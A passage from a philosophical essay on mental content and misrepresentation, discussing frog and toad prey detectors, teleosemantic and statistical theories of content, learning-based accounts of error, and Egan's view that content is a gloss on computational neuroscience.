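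The usual reply is that causes can separate coextensive properties, which belong to exactly the same things, even if nobody has either property in mind. Suppose that the bottles with red caps in a cupboard all contain acid, and no other bottles do. If someone drinks from one, the acid will burn them and the colour of the cap won't. In a comment published by Leiter Reports (2010), the philosopher Elliott Sober says that there can likewise be selection for one of two coextensive traits and not for the other. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) also notes that Fodor relies on the fact that we can't always replace one term in a statement about "selection for" with another that applies to the same things. But this is also true of statements about causes, as the bottles show.

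I find this reply convincing against Fodor's general claim. It helps less with the frog, because different properties of the fly mattered at different stages. The fly's size, colour and movement caused the frog to detect it, and its nutrients then kept the frog alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a population of antelopes. A change in the shape of their haemoglobin let them take up more oxygen, so they could move to higher ground. There they found richer pasture and became healthier. Evolution selected the new haemoglobin for all of these effects. Similarly, it selected the frog's detector both for responding to small dark moving things and for getting the frog fed. This problem would remain even in a pond full of pellets, where many small dark moving things are not food.

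*Darwin and Disjunction* argues that a representational state counts as a solution to an evolutionary problem only under certain descriptions, and that biologists who study foraging depend on this. "Finds food", unlike "finds black dots", describes a solution to the problem of getting enough energy. That is a good reason to prefer "food" if we are interested in that problem. But the frog's ancestors also had to detect their prey from the light that reached their eyes, and "finds small dark moving things" describes a solution to that problem.

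### The toad experiments

Toads give better evidence than Lettvin's frogs because researchers have recorded brain activity in hunting toads. Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* summarises experiments that began in the early 1960s. In the basic experiment, Ewert's group moved a black shape in a circle around a common toad, against a white background, and counted how often the toad turned towards it.

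The toads' response depended on how the shape was oriented relative to its movement. Lengthening a stripe along its direction of movement made it more like prey, within limits, while lengthening it across that direction made it less like prey. The laboratory called a stripe moving lengthwise a "worm" and one moving broadside an "anti-worm". A horizontal stripe is therefore a worm if it moves sideways and an anti-worm if it moves up or down.

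T5.2 neurons in the toad's optic tectum show the same preference, though no type of cell in the retina does. When a worm-like stripe entered the part of the scene that one of these neurons responds to, the neuron's firing rate rose sharply, and the toad began to turn shortly after the peak. When the same stripe moved broadside, the neuron fired only once or twice and the toad stayed still. Electrical stimulation of the tectum near such cells makes a toad turn or snap as if prey were there. The 1959 frog study lacked this kind of evidence about function.

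The preference depends on a neighbouring region, the pretectal thalamus. Some cells there respond to large objects, or to objects that extend across their direction of movement, and inhibit the T5.2 neurons. A broadside stripe therefore excites a T5.2 neuron by one route and suppresses it by another. When Ewert's group destroyed this region on one side of the brain, the neuron they were recording from fired in very strong bursts and no longer distinguished worms from anti-worms. The toad's behaviour changed in the same way, so that any moving object could set off prey-catching, and the toad no longer tried to escape from threats.

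Another result helps with the worry that the cells might represent a patch on the retina. The group moved a square around freely moving toads, varying its size and its distance. Cells in the retina responded to how large the square looked from where the toad was sitting, but cells in the tectum responded to its actual size. So the tectal cells, at least, seem to track something about the object and not just the patch it casts. (We should be careful about applying all this to frogs. The preference for worm-like shapes is strongest in common toads and weakest in water frogs.)

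Ewert thinks "prey detector" is a better name for a T5.2 neuron than "worm detector", because the neuron responds most strongly to worm-like objects but also responds to others. Ewert defines the prey category by what toads try to catch, which includes a moving strip of cardboard as well as beetles, woodlice and millipedes, so the name "prey detector" doesn't support "food" as the description.

### Two explanations of one strike

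Neander uses these experiments to argue that a T5.2 neuron's firing represents something like "small, elongated and moving lengthwise". On Neander's theory, a sensory state represents whatever the visual system has the function of responding to by producing that state. Evolution can only have selected a sensitivity that the animal's ancestors had. Toads are sensitive to an object's shape and movement but not to its nutritional value, so their visual system can't have the function of responding to nutrition. By the same reasoning, the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving.

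Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, mentions a red earthworm, *Eisenia foetida*, that separates the two candidates. It is distasteful to toads, but it makes their T5.2 neurons fire and they try to catch it. We have to refer to the worm's shape and movement to explain how the toad's visual circuit handles it. Calling it "prey" wouldn't help, and might not even be true.

Millikan works out what a signal means by starting from the systems that use it. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that have different alarm calls for different predators. They run into the trees when they hear one call, which helps if there is a leopard, and look up when they hear another, which helps if there is an eagle. On this view, a call means whatever makes the response useful for the monkeys' survival. Similarly, snapping helped a frog's ancestors when it brought food to their stomachs,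 so the signal that causes the snap means "food". The signal can mean this even if the food doesn't look like food, because Millikan distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it.

The two theories can give very different accounts of what a state represents, as in an imaginary example from the philosopher Paul Pietroski, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Creatures called kimu have evolved an attraction to red, which leads them up a hill to see the sunrise and keeps them away from predators called snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state that sends them uphill represents a place with fewer snorf. But the kimu might not recognise a snorf if they saw one, and they would eagerly join a group of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them. On Neander's theory, the state represents red.

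The flag shows that the kimu respond to red, which Millikan never denied. Her theory explains why seeking red was worthwhile. The toad's case is similar. In a garden where everything elongated and moving is edible, "elongated and moving" and "food" apply to the same things, but Neander uses the first to explain how the toad's detector works, and Millikan uses the second to explain why using it has been successful.

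Schulte argues in *How Frogs See the World* that we should ask which content fits the best scientific explanations of the animal's behaviour. By that test, "food" leaves out size, darkness and movement, which the explanations need, and adds nutritional value, which they don't. Egan, in *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science* (2022), agrees that Neander has won the argument among teleosemanticists, but doubts that the label explains anything. Both judgements are reasonable for explaining vision, but less persuasive for explaining why the toad has this visual system and not one that prefers broadside stripes.

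Even the question about success has more answers than "food". Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, considers a dragonfly that hunts mosquitoes. The hunt succeeds because a mosquito is nutritious, small enough and not poisonous. Manolo Martínez suggests that the content is the natural kind that explains why these properties occur together, which for the frog would be something like "fly". So each of the three labels is supported by a theory, and each theory aims to explain something different.

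Collier accepts two contents at once. "Wormy" explains how the toad's circuit operates, and "prey" explains why the toad's behaviour is appropriate. The second claim relies on an argument from the philosopher Carolyn Price. If you look at a barometer and pick up an umbrella, we infer that you expect rain, because picking up an umbrella makes sense only if you do. Likewise, catching prey makes sense only if there is prey to catch. But the argument works because the the description "catching prey" already mentions prey. If we had called the same movement "striking at something elongated", it would have been appropriate whenever something elongated was there.

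### Behaviour needs a description too

The hardest problem for the bridging-law proposal is that the zoologist and the physicist may also describe behaviour in different vocabularies. The proposal relies on both their laws leading to the same behaviour, but one may describe it as "snaps at flies" and the other as "snaps at small dark moving things". Each may then find that the behaviour supports their own theory.

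Suppose they show a frog 10 flies and 10 pellets, and it snaps at 9 of each. They could score the session like this:

| What happened | Scored as trying to catch flies | Scored as trying to catch small dark moving things |
|---|---|---|
| 9 snaps at flies | Right | Right |
| 1 fly ignored | Wrong | Wrong |
| 9 snaps at pellets | Wrong | Right |
| 1 pellet ignored | Right | Wrong |
| Total right, out of 20 | 10 | 18 |

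The physicist might say that her description is better because the frog is more successful under it. But a frog can be bad at catching flies, and the zoologist thinks this one is.

Ewert's toads provide a real example. When a black stripe moves lengthwise over a white background, toads snap at its front end, where a worm's head would be. When a white stripe moves over a black background, they snap at its back end and usually miss. Ewert notes that only the first response is effective as prey-catching, but that physiologically the toad does the same thing both times. It strikes where the scene gets darker, which is at the front of a black stripe but the back of a white one. So we can describe the toad as aiming at its prey and often missing, or as aiming at a darkening edge and finding it.

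One reply is to describe behaviour as bare movement, such as a turn of 30 degrees or an extension of the tongue. The zoologist and the physicist could agree about how far the frog's tongue went. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports that the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of content uses movement in this way. In his theory, a state represents something if the animal recruited the state both for indicating that thing and for causing a bodily movement.

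Bare movements are awkward to generalise about, however. When Ewert's group counted how often a toad turned towards a stripe, they counted left and right turns together, and large and small ones. All these turns bring the toad round to face the object, and we can say that without saying what kind of object it is. Similarly, a researcher can record that the frog's tongue landed within a few millimetres of the thing on the thread, and leave open whether the frog was trying to catch a fly.

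This works because "snaps at" has two meanings. It can mean that the tongue goes towards a certain object. If that object is both a fly and a small dark moving thing, a frog that snaps at the fly also snaps at the small dark moving thing, and both observers can accept the same record. The phrase can also mean that the frog is trying to get a certain kind of thing, and then the two descriptions compete. But a record of what the frog was trying to get already attributes an aim to it, so it can't be neutral evidence about what the frog represents.

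The observer's choice therefore doesn't have to affect the data, but neutral data contain no successes or failures. Dretske himself gives the example of some ocean bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that steer them along the Earth's magnetic field, down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can survive. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria follow it upwards and die. A record of their movements shows that they followed the magnetic field both times, but not whether they made a mistake the second time.

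Another reply is that the capacity we want to explain determines the vocabulary. Shea's slogan is "externalist explanandum, externalist explanans", meaning that if what we are explaining involves something outside the animal, the explanation should too. Heemskerk adopts the same rule. We would refer to shape and movement to explain how a toad tells a worm-like stripe from a broadside one, but to food to explain how it stays fed.

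Observers can't invent these capacities. Ewert's experiments show that toads can tell the two stripes apart, and that they lose this capacity when a certain part of the brain is destroyed. Toads can't tell by sight that a piece of cardboard is inedible if it moves like a worm, so a theory on which they can is false whichever concepts an observer uses to state it.

One piece of behaviour can exercise several real capacities. Egan says that "toad food" is at odds with what toads can recognise, which is true if "recognise" means picking something out by sight. But she also calls the capacity she is explaining "prey-recognition". If we took that name literally, every strike at cardboard would be a failure of the capacity, and "prey" would seem to be the right content, but only because we had already put it in the name. To avoid this, we could first describe the capacity by what the animal can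 and can't tell apart and by what the behaviour does for it, and only then ask about content.

With that procedure, the observer chooses only the question about the toad, and the toad determines the answer. The procedure still allows more than one answer. When the T5.2 neuron fires at a bad-tasting earthworm, Collier can say that the firing represents the worm's shape correctly but misrepresents the worm as prey. It is less clear how to judge the strike that follows, since the toad got exactly the sort of thing its eyes had picked out but could not use it.

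## If the observer chooses the description, can the animal still be wrong?

In the earlier example, someone sees a cow through a window at night and takes it for a horse. She has made a mistake if her brain state means "horse", but not if it means "horse or cow at night". An observer who may choose either label may therefore choose whether she was wrong. That is hard to believe, because she will find that she was wrong when she goes out with a bridle, however anyone describes her brain.

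Bridging laws don't remove the difficulty. They may let anyone translate "represents a horse" into "represents a horse or a cow at night", but they don't translate "is mistaken". If the animal is looking at a cow at night, an observer who uses the first description has to call the state mistaken, and an observer who uses the second has to deny it.

A defender of free choice could stop calling the state simply "mistaken" and say instead that it is mistaken as a horse-state and correct as a horse-or-cow-state, just as an exam script can fail by one answer key and pass by another. This is consistent, but it prevents us from saying, as we wanted to, that the woman got something wrong by her own standard. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) quotes Dretske's warning that without a determinate function, one could excuse any error a system makes by "changing what it is supposed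 to be indicating".

So the animal needs its own standard of error. Philosophers have looked for one in the statistics of its responses, the function of its brain states, and what it would later learn.

### Bees and droneflies

For Usher and Eliasmith, a state represents the kind of thing it depends on most, and it misrepresents when something of another kind triggers it. This can happen even if nothing in the animal is broken. Usher regards mistakes as a normal part of how a noisy brain sorts things by probability.

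On this view, an animal can even be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Usher mentions a vulnerable animal that raises many false alarms. Suppose that of 1,000 rustles in the grass, predators make 10 and gusts of wind make 990. The animal's alarm state occurs for 9 of the 10 predators and 99 of the 990 gusts, so 99 of its 108 alarms are false. The state still represents predators on Usher's rule, because a predator produces it with probability 0.9 and a gust with probability 0.1.

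"Predator or gust" has a probability of only 0.108 under the same rule, because the rule favours narrow kinds. Similarly, "horse" scores higher than "horse or cow at night" if horses produce the woman's state more reliably than cows at night do. "Horse in good light" probably scores higher than "horse", though, and in that case she would also be mistaken when she recognised a horse at dusk. Still, the rule gives a reason independent of anyone's preference for simple labels to reject the disjunction.

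The rule works here because the animal responds more readily to the right thing than to the wrong one. Artiga and Sebastián describe a case in which the animal responds equally readily to both. The dronefly *Eristalis tenax* is harmless, but it looks and flies like a honeybee, and predators that avoid bees avoid it too. Suppose a bee produces a certain state in the predator with probability 0.6, and so does a dronefly. Forty per cent of the insects are bees and 60 per cent are droneflies.

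Out of 100 such insects, the state then occurs for 24 bees and 36 droneflies. It is wrong 36 times out of 60 if it means "bee", and never wrong if it means "bee or dronefly". Usher's inequality requires one candidate to score higher than the other, but both score 0.6, so the state represents neither. Artiga and Sebastián think it obviously represents bees, or something like "dangerous animal", because otherwise it would be a mystery why the predator leaves good food alone.

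The tie may not last. When most bee-like insects are harmless, a predator benefits from risking an attack, so bees gain by looking less like their mimics. If bees evolve that way, droneflies will produce the state more reliably than bees do. By Usher's rule, the state would then represent droneflies, and a predator that fled from a real bee would be making a mistake.

Artiga and Sebastián also complain that content shouldn't depend on how common things are, as if we could change what a frog's state means by killing some bees. This doesn't quite fit Usher's inequality, because killing bees makes them rarer but doesn't change how reliably each one produces the state. It does fit the averaged measure of mutual information. Suppose that one of these insects is in view a tenth of the time, in the same proportions, and that nothing else produces the state. "Dronefly or not" then carries 0.11 bits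 about the state and "bee or not" carries 0.07. If we exchange the numbers of bees and droneflies, "bee" comes out ahead, although the predator is the same. ("Bee-looking insect or not" beats both, with 0.23.)

Usher could accept the tie. In a footnote about people who can't tell beeches from elms, he allows that they may have one "blended" representation covering both trees. The predator's state could likewise cover both bees and droneflies, in which case none of its 60 responses would be an error. That may well be right for a simple predator, but Artiga and Sebastián point out that it is much less plausible for people. A person can think about bees, and not just about things that look like bees, while living among droneflies and calling most of them bees.

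An animal with one ambiguous state can have exactly the same statistics as an animal that keeps misapplying an unambiguous state. Relaxing the inequality to admit ties, or near ties as Rupert does, gives both animals the ambiguous content. We couldn't tell from the probabilities that the second animal is wrong about half the time.

### What the state is for

Teleosemanticists try to explain the difference by what the state is for. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping kept earlier animals alive, which is why hearts exist today. Pumping is therefore their function. A heart that has stopped beating still has that function but is failing to perform it. If a brain state can have the function of indicating something, it can fail in the same way, and teleosemanticists count that failure as misrepresentation.

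The predator's ancestors benefited from avoiding bees, because bees sting, but avoiding droneflies only lost them some meals. On a theory that bases a state's meaning on such benefits, the state means "bee" or "stinging insect", and 36 of its 60 occurrences are mistakes. Killing bees today wouldn't change this, since it wouldn't change why the ancestors survived.

Usher objects that misrepresentation needn't involve any malfunction. The predator's eyes and brain are working well when it avoids a dronefly. But something can fail to perform its function without being broken, just as a working mousetrap may catch nothing all night.

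Other objections are harder to answer. Neander has said that a male hoverfly misrepresents if he chases an infertile female. Usher finds this implausible, because the male has found a female hoverfly and was only unlucky that she was infertile. Usher also doubts that evolution can give content to concepts that people learn, such as "football".

Dretske's theory is meant for learned states. Suppose a bird gets food by eating a fly. Learning then connects the neural state that indicated the fly to the movements of eating, so that later flies trigger those movements through that state. Dretske distinguishes the fly that triggers the behaviour today from the past events that wired the bird this way. The state came to control eating because it indicated flies, so it now has the function of indicating them.

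Buckner describes a dilemma for this theory. If the theory requires that the state occurred only in response to flies during learning, the state's content is clear, but animals make mistakes while they learn and the theory can't account for those mistakes. If a looser correlation is enough, the state was also correlated with houseflies, prey and small dark moving specks. Reinforcement would have acted on all of these correlations to some degree, so it is unclear which one fixed the state's function.

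Usher's main counterexample is the experiment with the monkeys that sorted cats from dogs. *Categorical representation of visual stimuli in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2001) first reported it, and *Visual Categorization and the Primate Prefrontal Cortex* (Freedman, Riesenhuber and colleagues, 2002) described it more fully. The researchers used a computer to blend images of three cats and three dogs, and counted a picture as a cat if more than half of the blend came from cats. Two monkeys saw one picture, waited a second and then saw another. They earned juice by releasing a lever if both pictures belonged to the same category. They were right about 90 per cent of the time, even with pictures that were 60 per cent cat and 40 per cent dog.

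Of 395 cells in the prefrontal cortex, 96 responded differently to cats and dogs. Many of these responded similarly to a pure cat and a 60 per cent cat, but differently to a 60 per cent cat and a 60 per cent dog. The researchers then retrained one monkey to sort the same pictures into three new groups, each built around one cat and one dog. Afterwards they found no trace of the old categories in the cells. Their index is positive when cells respond more differently to pictures from different categories than to pictures from the same category. During the delay, it was 0.08 for the new groups and −0.03 for the old ones.

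Usher argues that if history determines content, a cell long trained on cats should still represent cats even after it starts responding to something else. A historical theorist could reply that only the latest training counts. Usher thinks this reply gives up the claim that history determines content, because the latest training matters only through its effect on how the cell responds.

Freedman and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that any one cell switched, because they compared two samples of cells from similar places in the cortex. Reinert, Hübener and colleagues (2021), in *Mouse prefrontal cortex represents learned rules for categorization*, followed individual cells while mice learned to sort stimuli, and found that the cells took on different roles when the rule changed.

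Even if single cells do switch, a follower of Dretske can say that retraining gave them a new function, because rewards rewired the monkey. On this view, content depends on a cell's function rather than its current response. Suppose an injury makes a cat cell start responding to dogs. On Usher's theory, if the change is complete, the cell now correctly represents dogs. On Dretske's, it still has the function of indicating cats, so it misrepresents dogs as cats. Dretske's verdict seems better, at least while the rest of the brain still treats the cell's activity as a sign of a cat.

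The monkeys also show how an observer's choice can create a standard for an animal. They had never seen cats or dogs, and the researchers chose the boundary between the two categories. But that boundary mattered to the monkeys only after they were trained on it. If the researchers had only written down new labels, the same responses would still have been correct.

The monkeys also applied this standard when rewards couldn't teach them how to sort the pictures. When a picture was only 53 per cent cat, the researchers gave rewards at random, but the monkeys still sorted such pictures according to the boundary about 65 per cent of the time. Calling the other 35 per cent errors means judging them by a rule that the monkeys had learned from clearer cases.

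It can also be unclear where in the animal a mistake occurred. On trials where the monkeys gave the wrong answer, the cells' activity still differed between cats and dogs while the first picture was on the screen, but the difference disappeared during the delay. So the monkeys seem to have answered wrongly because the information was lost before they could use it, rather than because these cells responded to a cat as if it were a dog when it appeared.

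A theory that relies on history has another drawback. In one thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and molecules happen to form an exact copy of a living man. This "swampman" behaves just as the original would, but has no ancestors and has never learned anything. According to the historical theories, none of his brain states has a function, so he has no beliefs and can't be mistaken about anything. Usher finds this hard to accept, and holds that if the swampman can identify water as well as we can, he means the same thing by "water" as we do.

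People disagree about how much such a fanciful case should count. A defender of functions can say that the swampman's heart has no function either, although it pumps, and that we are misled by how much he resembles people who do have a history. The first bird born with a new kind of bee detector is a less fanciful case. Its detector has no selection history, so on the functional view only its descendants' detectors could be wrong about bees, which seems odd. Learning could supply the missing history, but only after the bird had been stung a few times.

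*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (Wentworth and Petersen, 2025), a dialogue between an AI researcher and a philosopher, raises the problem of error for artificial neural networks. Researchers often label a network's internal activity by looking for correlations, for example a pattern that occurs when, and only when, horses are involved. If they find one that occurs for horses and sometimes for cows at night, they might conclude that it has several meanings, when in fact it means "horse" and the network sometimes mistakes cows for horses. Correlations alone can't distinguish these two possibilities, so Wentworth suggests asking what training selected the pattern for, though he isn't sure this is the right approach. Petersen adds that a language model that produces "the earth is flat" may not be wrong by its own standard, since it may be predicting the next words well.

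### What the animal would learn

A reader who commented on the dialogue prefers to look at what the state leads someone to expect. Suppose the woman at the window is about to shine a torch on the animal. If she confidently expects a horse and sees a cow, she was wrong. If she thinks brown fur and black and white patches are equally likely, her state may mean "horse or cow at night". Another commenter imagines a friend telling her that the animal was a cow, as she could have seen from its horns. If her state then stops occurring for cows, its earlier occurrence was a mistake.

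Buckner developed a theory of this kind, in which a state's content is whatever property error-correcting learning would most likely make the state track better, if learning changed the state at all. The state can therefore often fail to track that property while the animal is still learning. Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. She couldn't yet tell cats from tigers, but we expect her to learn, so it makes sense to say that she misapplied a concept of cats rather than that her concept covers both cats and tigers.

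This would be circular if the learner had to know already what its states represent. Buckner answers that it only has to compare what it expected with what it senses next. A hunter's decoy might fool an animal into a state that it usually enters in response to ducks. The animal then expects quacking and feathers. When they don't come, it can give more weight to quacking in future and less to shape, without being told that there was no duck. Some of its changes will be for the worse, but these will produce more failed predictions, so they are less likely to last.

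Buckner quotes Fodor's remark that frogs are prepared to go on snapping at pellets "forever", while a person who swats at something that only looks like a fly can usually recover. If frogs can't learn the difference, the fibre has no content of this forward-looking kind, though Buckner thinks it may have simpler kinds from natural selection or basic associative learning. Experiments could settle whether frogs can learn the difference, and the answer doesn't depend on how anyone describes the fibre.

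The theory has already suggested an experiment for a case where two descriptions seemed to fit all the data. Ravens hide food more carefully when another raven is watching. They might represent that the other raven can see them, or only the direction of its gaze. In 2016 Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner taught ravens to look through a peephole and steal food that they had watched a person hide. Later the ravens hid their own food beside a covered window with an open peephole, while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They behaved as if another raven were watching them, although there was no gaze to follow. Some sceptics are still unconvinced, but the result is easier to explain if the ravens represented seeing.

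Whether the predator makes a mistake when it avoids droneflies depends on what it could learn. If it avoids every insect that looks like a bee, it never finds out that most of them are harmless, so we have to ask what would happen if it tried some. If it would learn to use a visible difference between bees and droneflies, its state meant "bee" all along, and its 36 responses to droneflies were mistakes. If it could never detect a difference, it could learn only that about 40 per cent of these insects sting. Buckner would not say that its state represents a distinction it could never learn to make. The state would mean something like "bee-looking insect", and the 36 responses would not be mistakes.

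*Conceptual Flux* argues that learning replaces a concept rather than correcting it. According to the paper, no naturalistic theory of content allows for misrepresentation, and what we call finding an error is giving up one concept for a more useful one. On this view, Buckner's daughter had a concept that covered tigers and applied it correctly, and later she acquired another.

Buckner can reply that some changes are much more likely than others. Given what the girl already associates with cats, and what she will probably meet, her concept was likely to end up picking out cats. But he admits that in different surroundings it might have ended up picking out tigers, or split in two. This makes content depend on the environment, which recalls the complaint about killing bees. Two girls with identical brains could mean different things by "kitty" because one lives beside a tiger park. That is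 an odd consequence, but a content realist can accept it, since where a girl lives isn't a matter of interpretation.

### Writing the standard into a law

The defender of free choice relied on bridging laws, so we can ask whether such a law could define error without using the content it is meant to justify. "The state is wrong if and only if it occurs and there is no bee" fails, because someone had to choose "bee" to write it.

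Usher's standard suggests that the state is wrong if and only if its cause is not of the kind that most reliably produces it. This test doesn't mention content, but it needs a list of kinds, and which kind most reliably produces the state can depend on the list, as it did for flies and pellets. If bees produced the state slightly more reliably than droneflies, avoiding a dronefly would be an error for an observer who listed the two separately, but not for one who listed only bee-looking insects and everything else. We could base the list on what the animal can tell apart, but then always confusing two things would never count as an error, and the animal's only errors would be occasional slips.

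A functional law might be that a state is wrong if and only if acting on it fails to bring the benefit that explains why such states exist. This law doesn't change with the observer's vocabulary. A scientist with no word for droneflies couldn't report the predator's 36 mistakes, but the predator would still have missed 36 meals without avoiding any stings.

However, under this law, too many cases count as errors. A frog that catches a fly and chokes on it gets no benefit, and neither does the male hoverfly with the infertile female, yet both seem to have recognised what was in front of them. We could limit the law to failures that happen because the state was wrong about the world, but that brings the notion of content back into the law. Neander avoids counting the choking frog's case as an error by tying function to the features that the visual system responds to. But then the predator's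 state is about things that look like bees, so avoiding a dronefly is not an error, and we have the same dispute as with the toad.

For a learner, the law could be "The state is wrong if and only if what follows makes the animal revise it". A researcher could in principle check this by comparing the activity that the brain predicted with the activity that it received, without saying what either is about. But the animal's prediction can fail when it has correctly identified a duck, if the duck stays silent, and can succeed when it has mistaken a perfect decoy for a duck. A failed prediction is therefore good evidence of a mistake, but it isn't the mistake itself. Buckner would define the mistake by what learning would eventually settle on, and would identify that with a statistical test like Rupert's, Usher's or Eliasmith's. He thinks that the differences between these tests matter less once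 learning has narrowed the candidates. That is plausible for "duck" against "decoy", which a learner can come to tell apart, but less so for "duck" against "thing that looks, sounds and feels like a duck".

Buckner's definition also requires the learning to be "properly functioning", and the sensory expectations that the learning starts from already have simpler kinds of content. So the theory needs some account of function and basic content before it can explain what a more sophisticated animal gets wrong. It also doesn't obviously explain how the swampman could be wrong, unless his learning can function properly without a history.

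None of these laws justifies the observer in treating "horse" and "horse or cow at night" as equally good descriptions. The woman at the window would take back her judgement if she saw the animal by torchlight, whichever label the observer uses. The frog is a better case for free choice. If it would go on snapping at pellets whatever happened to it, we can't appeal to a later judgement and have only the functions of its visual system to go by. Those functions include both getting food and responding to small dark moving things, and snapping at a pellet is a mistake by the first but not by the second.

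## Does the observer's choice show that content explains nothing?

Egan thinks a scientist should stop looking for the correct label if the functions of the frog's visual system support both "food" and "small dark moving thing". In a footnote, she lists candidates such as "fly", "food", "fly or BB" (a BB is an airgun pellet) and "undetached fly part", and calls it "something of a fool's errand" to decide which is correct. She thinks a scientist can explain how the frog feeds without attributing any content to its brain states. On this view, the scientist is free to choose the label because the explanation doesn't depend on it.

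An observer's freedom to choose the concepts would not by itself show that content explains nothing. People choose between inches and centimetres, but a plank's length still explains why it doesn't fit a gap. Egan also has to show that a scientist who left content out could explain just as much.

### The theory and its gloss

Egan divides a scientific account of a capacity such as vision into a "theory proper" and a "gloss". In a later paper that Heemskerk quotes, she lists what the theory proper contains:

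- the mathematical function that the mechanism computes
- the algorithms, structures and processes involved in computing it
- facts about what the mechanism's states normally covary with in the surroundings, which she calls the ecological component

Statements about content belong to the gloss, which shows readers how the theory answers the question they started with.

Her main example is a filter that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed as an early stage of vision. The filter receives the brightness of each point in the retinal image and calculates how brightness changes across it. Mathematically, it blurs the image with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) function and takes the Laplacian, a kind of second derivative. The output changes sign wherever the brightness changes sharply.

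Suppose a row of eight points has brightness 2, 2, 2, 4, 8, 10, 10, 10 after blurring. A simple version of the second derivative adds a point's two neighbours and subtracts twice the point's own value. For the six points that have two neighbours, this gives 0, 2, 2, −2, −2, 0. The sign changes between the fourth and fifth points, where the brightness jumps from 4 to 8. Jumps like this often occur at the edges of objects, so a scientist may say that a state further along in the process represents an edge.

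A scientist can describe the filter's arithmetic without mentioning edges. Egan points out that the filter would compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently, or as part of an auditory system. To explain why the filter helps us see, the scientist must add that sharp changes in brightness usually coincide with boundaries in the scene. This is a fact about our surroundings, so it belongs to the ecological component. Egan thinks that once the explanation includes the arithmetic and this fact, saying that a state represents an edge makes the explanation easier to follow but adds nothing to it.

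For the frog, the theory proper would describe what the fibre's circuit computes from the light and how the fibre's firing leads to a snap. Its ecological component would add that most small dark moving things near a pond are flies, and that flies are nutritious. These facts explain why the frog snaps, why snapping usually feeds it and why it also snaps at pellets. Each of the three labels refers to something the ecological component already mentions.

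The linguist Noam Chomsky goes further than Egan. He holds that there is "no meaningful question" about whether the frog's state is about a fly or a moving dot, and regards talk of content as an informal way of presenting the theory. Egan agrees that content is not part of the theory proper, but thinks Chomsky underestimates what the gloss is for. Scientists wanted to know how animals see, grasp things and find food, all of which an animal can do well or badly. A theory stated in second derivatives doesn't obviously explain this until someone says which numbers relate to edges.

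### Edges, shadows and "edgedows"

Egan makes up a story to show that the choice of content can rest on practical concerns. A mechanism called Visua calculates depth from small mismatches in the retinal image. On Earth its states covary with edges. On Twin Earth light behaves differently, and the states of an identical mechanism covary with shadows, which help the creatures there to see where things are. A scientist writes a textbook for Earth that describes Visua as representing edges. Her publisher wants an edition that will sell on both planets, so she invents the word "edgedow", which covers edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall because readers now need an appendix to translate "edgedow" back into edges.

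"Edgedow" fits the natural facts as well as "edge" does. Readers on Earth preferred "edge" because it answered their questions. Egan thinks similar considerations govern real attributions of content. For example, if a state has too many different causes in the world, a scientist may decide to say that it represents a discontinuity in the image instead.

Egan also treats error as part of the gloss. In dim light, a shadow may put Visua into the state it usually enters for an edge. Visua computes the same function as always, but this time the computation doesn't help the animal see what is there. We call this a mistake because seeing what is there was the capacity we wanted to explain.

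The story shows that a scientist can change her vocabulary while the mechanism stays the same, but it is weaker evidence that content is a matter of convenience. Visua tracks edges and its twin tracks shadows because of how light behaves on the two planets, and the publisher had no influence on that. A realist could accept "edgedow" as a true but less specific description of both mechanisms, just as "fish" is true of both salmon and cod. This reply has a problem when Visua responds to a shadow on Earth as it would to an edge, because that response is an error if we use "edge" but not if we use "edgedow". Egan can answer that the dim light and the arithmetic explain the response whether or not we call it an error.

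Heemskerk reconstructs Egan's argument as setting two conditions for content to belong to the theory proper. Content must be essential, meaning that the theory sorts states into kinds partly by their content. It must also be naturalistic, meaning that a privileged natural relation, rather than the scientist's convenience, fixes it. In Egan's story, content is not essential, because Visua and its twin count as the same mechanism despite their different contents. The frog's content seems not to be naturalistic, because several labels fit the natural relations between the fibre and the pond.

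However, the mathematical part of the theory also has trouble meeting the naturalistic condition. Egan says that the filter's inputs and outputs represent numbers, and she includes this "mathematical content" in the theory proper. Yet she doubts that any of the usual natural relations could connect a neuron to a number. She also grants that scientists choose functions for a practical reason, since they pick from a "toolbox" of ones they already understand. Heemskerk adds that several functions can model the same neurons. If practical choices don't disqualify the mathematics, they can't be enough to disqualify content. Egan's argument is stronger if it relies on what we can still explain after leaving something out. Without the mathematics, we couldn't explain how the filter works, but apparently we still could without the word "edge".

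### One population, two contents

Neuroscientists used to ask mainly what a single neuron represents. They now often record hundreds of neurons together and ask what the whole population represents, and they regularly conclude that one population represents several things at once. In *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, Hacohen and Vishne call this "content multiplicity" and argue that it is incompatible with original content, meaning content that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

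They illustrate it with two neurons that both respond to two features of the world, X and Y. One neuron's activity is half of X plus half of Y, and the other's is half of X minus half of Y. If X is 6 and Y is 2, their activities are 4 and 2. Neither activity alone is enough to work out X or Y, but adding the activities gives 6, which is X, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2, which is Y.

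Their real example is an experiment by Mante and colleagues (2013), who recorded more than 1,000 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two macaques. The monkeys watched a cloud of flickering red and green dots. Some dots moved together to the left or right while the rest moved at random. A cue signalled whether the monkey should report the main direction or the main colour by looking at one of two targets. The experimenters varied what share of the dots moved together and what share were red.

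Most of the neurons responded to a mixture of motion, colour, the cue and the monkey's choice, but Mante's group could separate motion from colour in the population as a whole. They treated the activity of all the neurons at one moment as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The point's position along one direction varied with the dots' motion, and its position along another, roughly at right angles to the first, varied with their colour. The population carried information about both features on the same trials, and even the feature the monkey was supposed to ignore slightly affected its answers.

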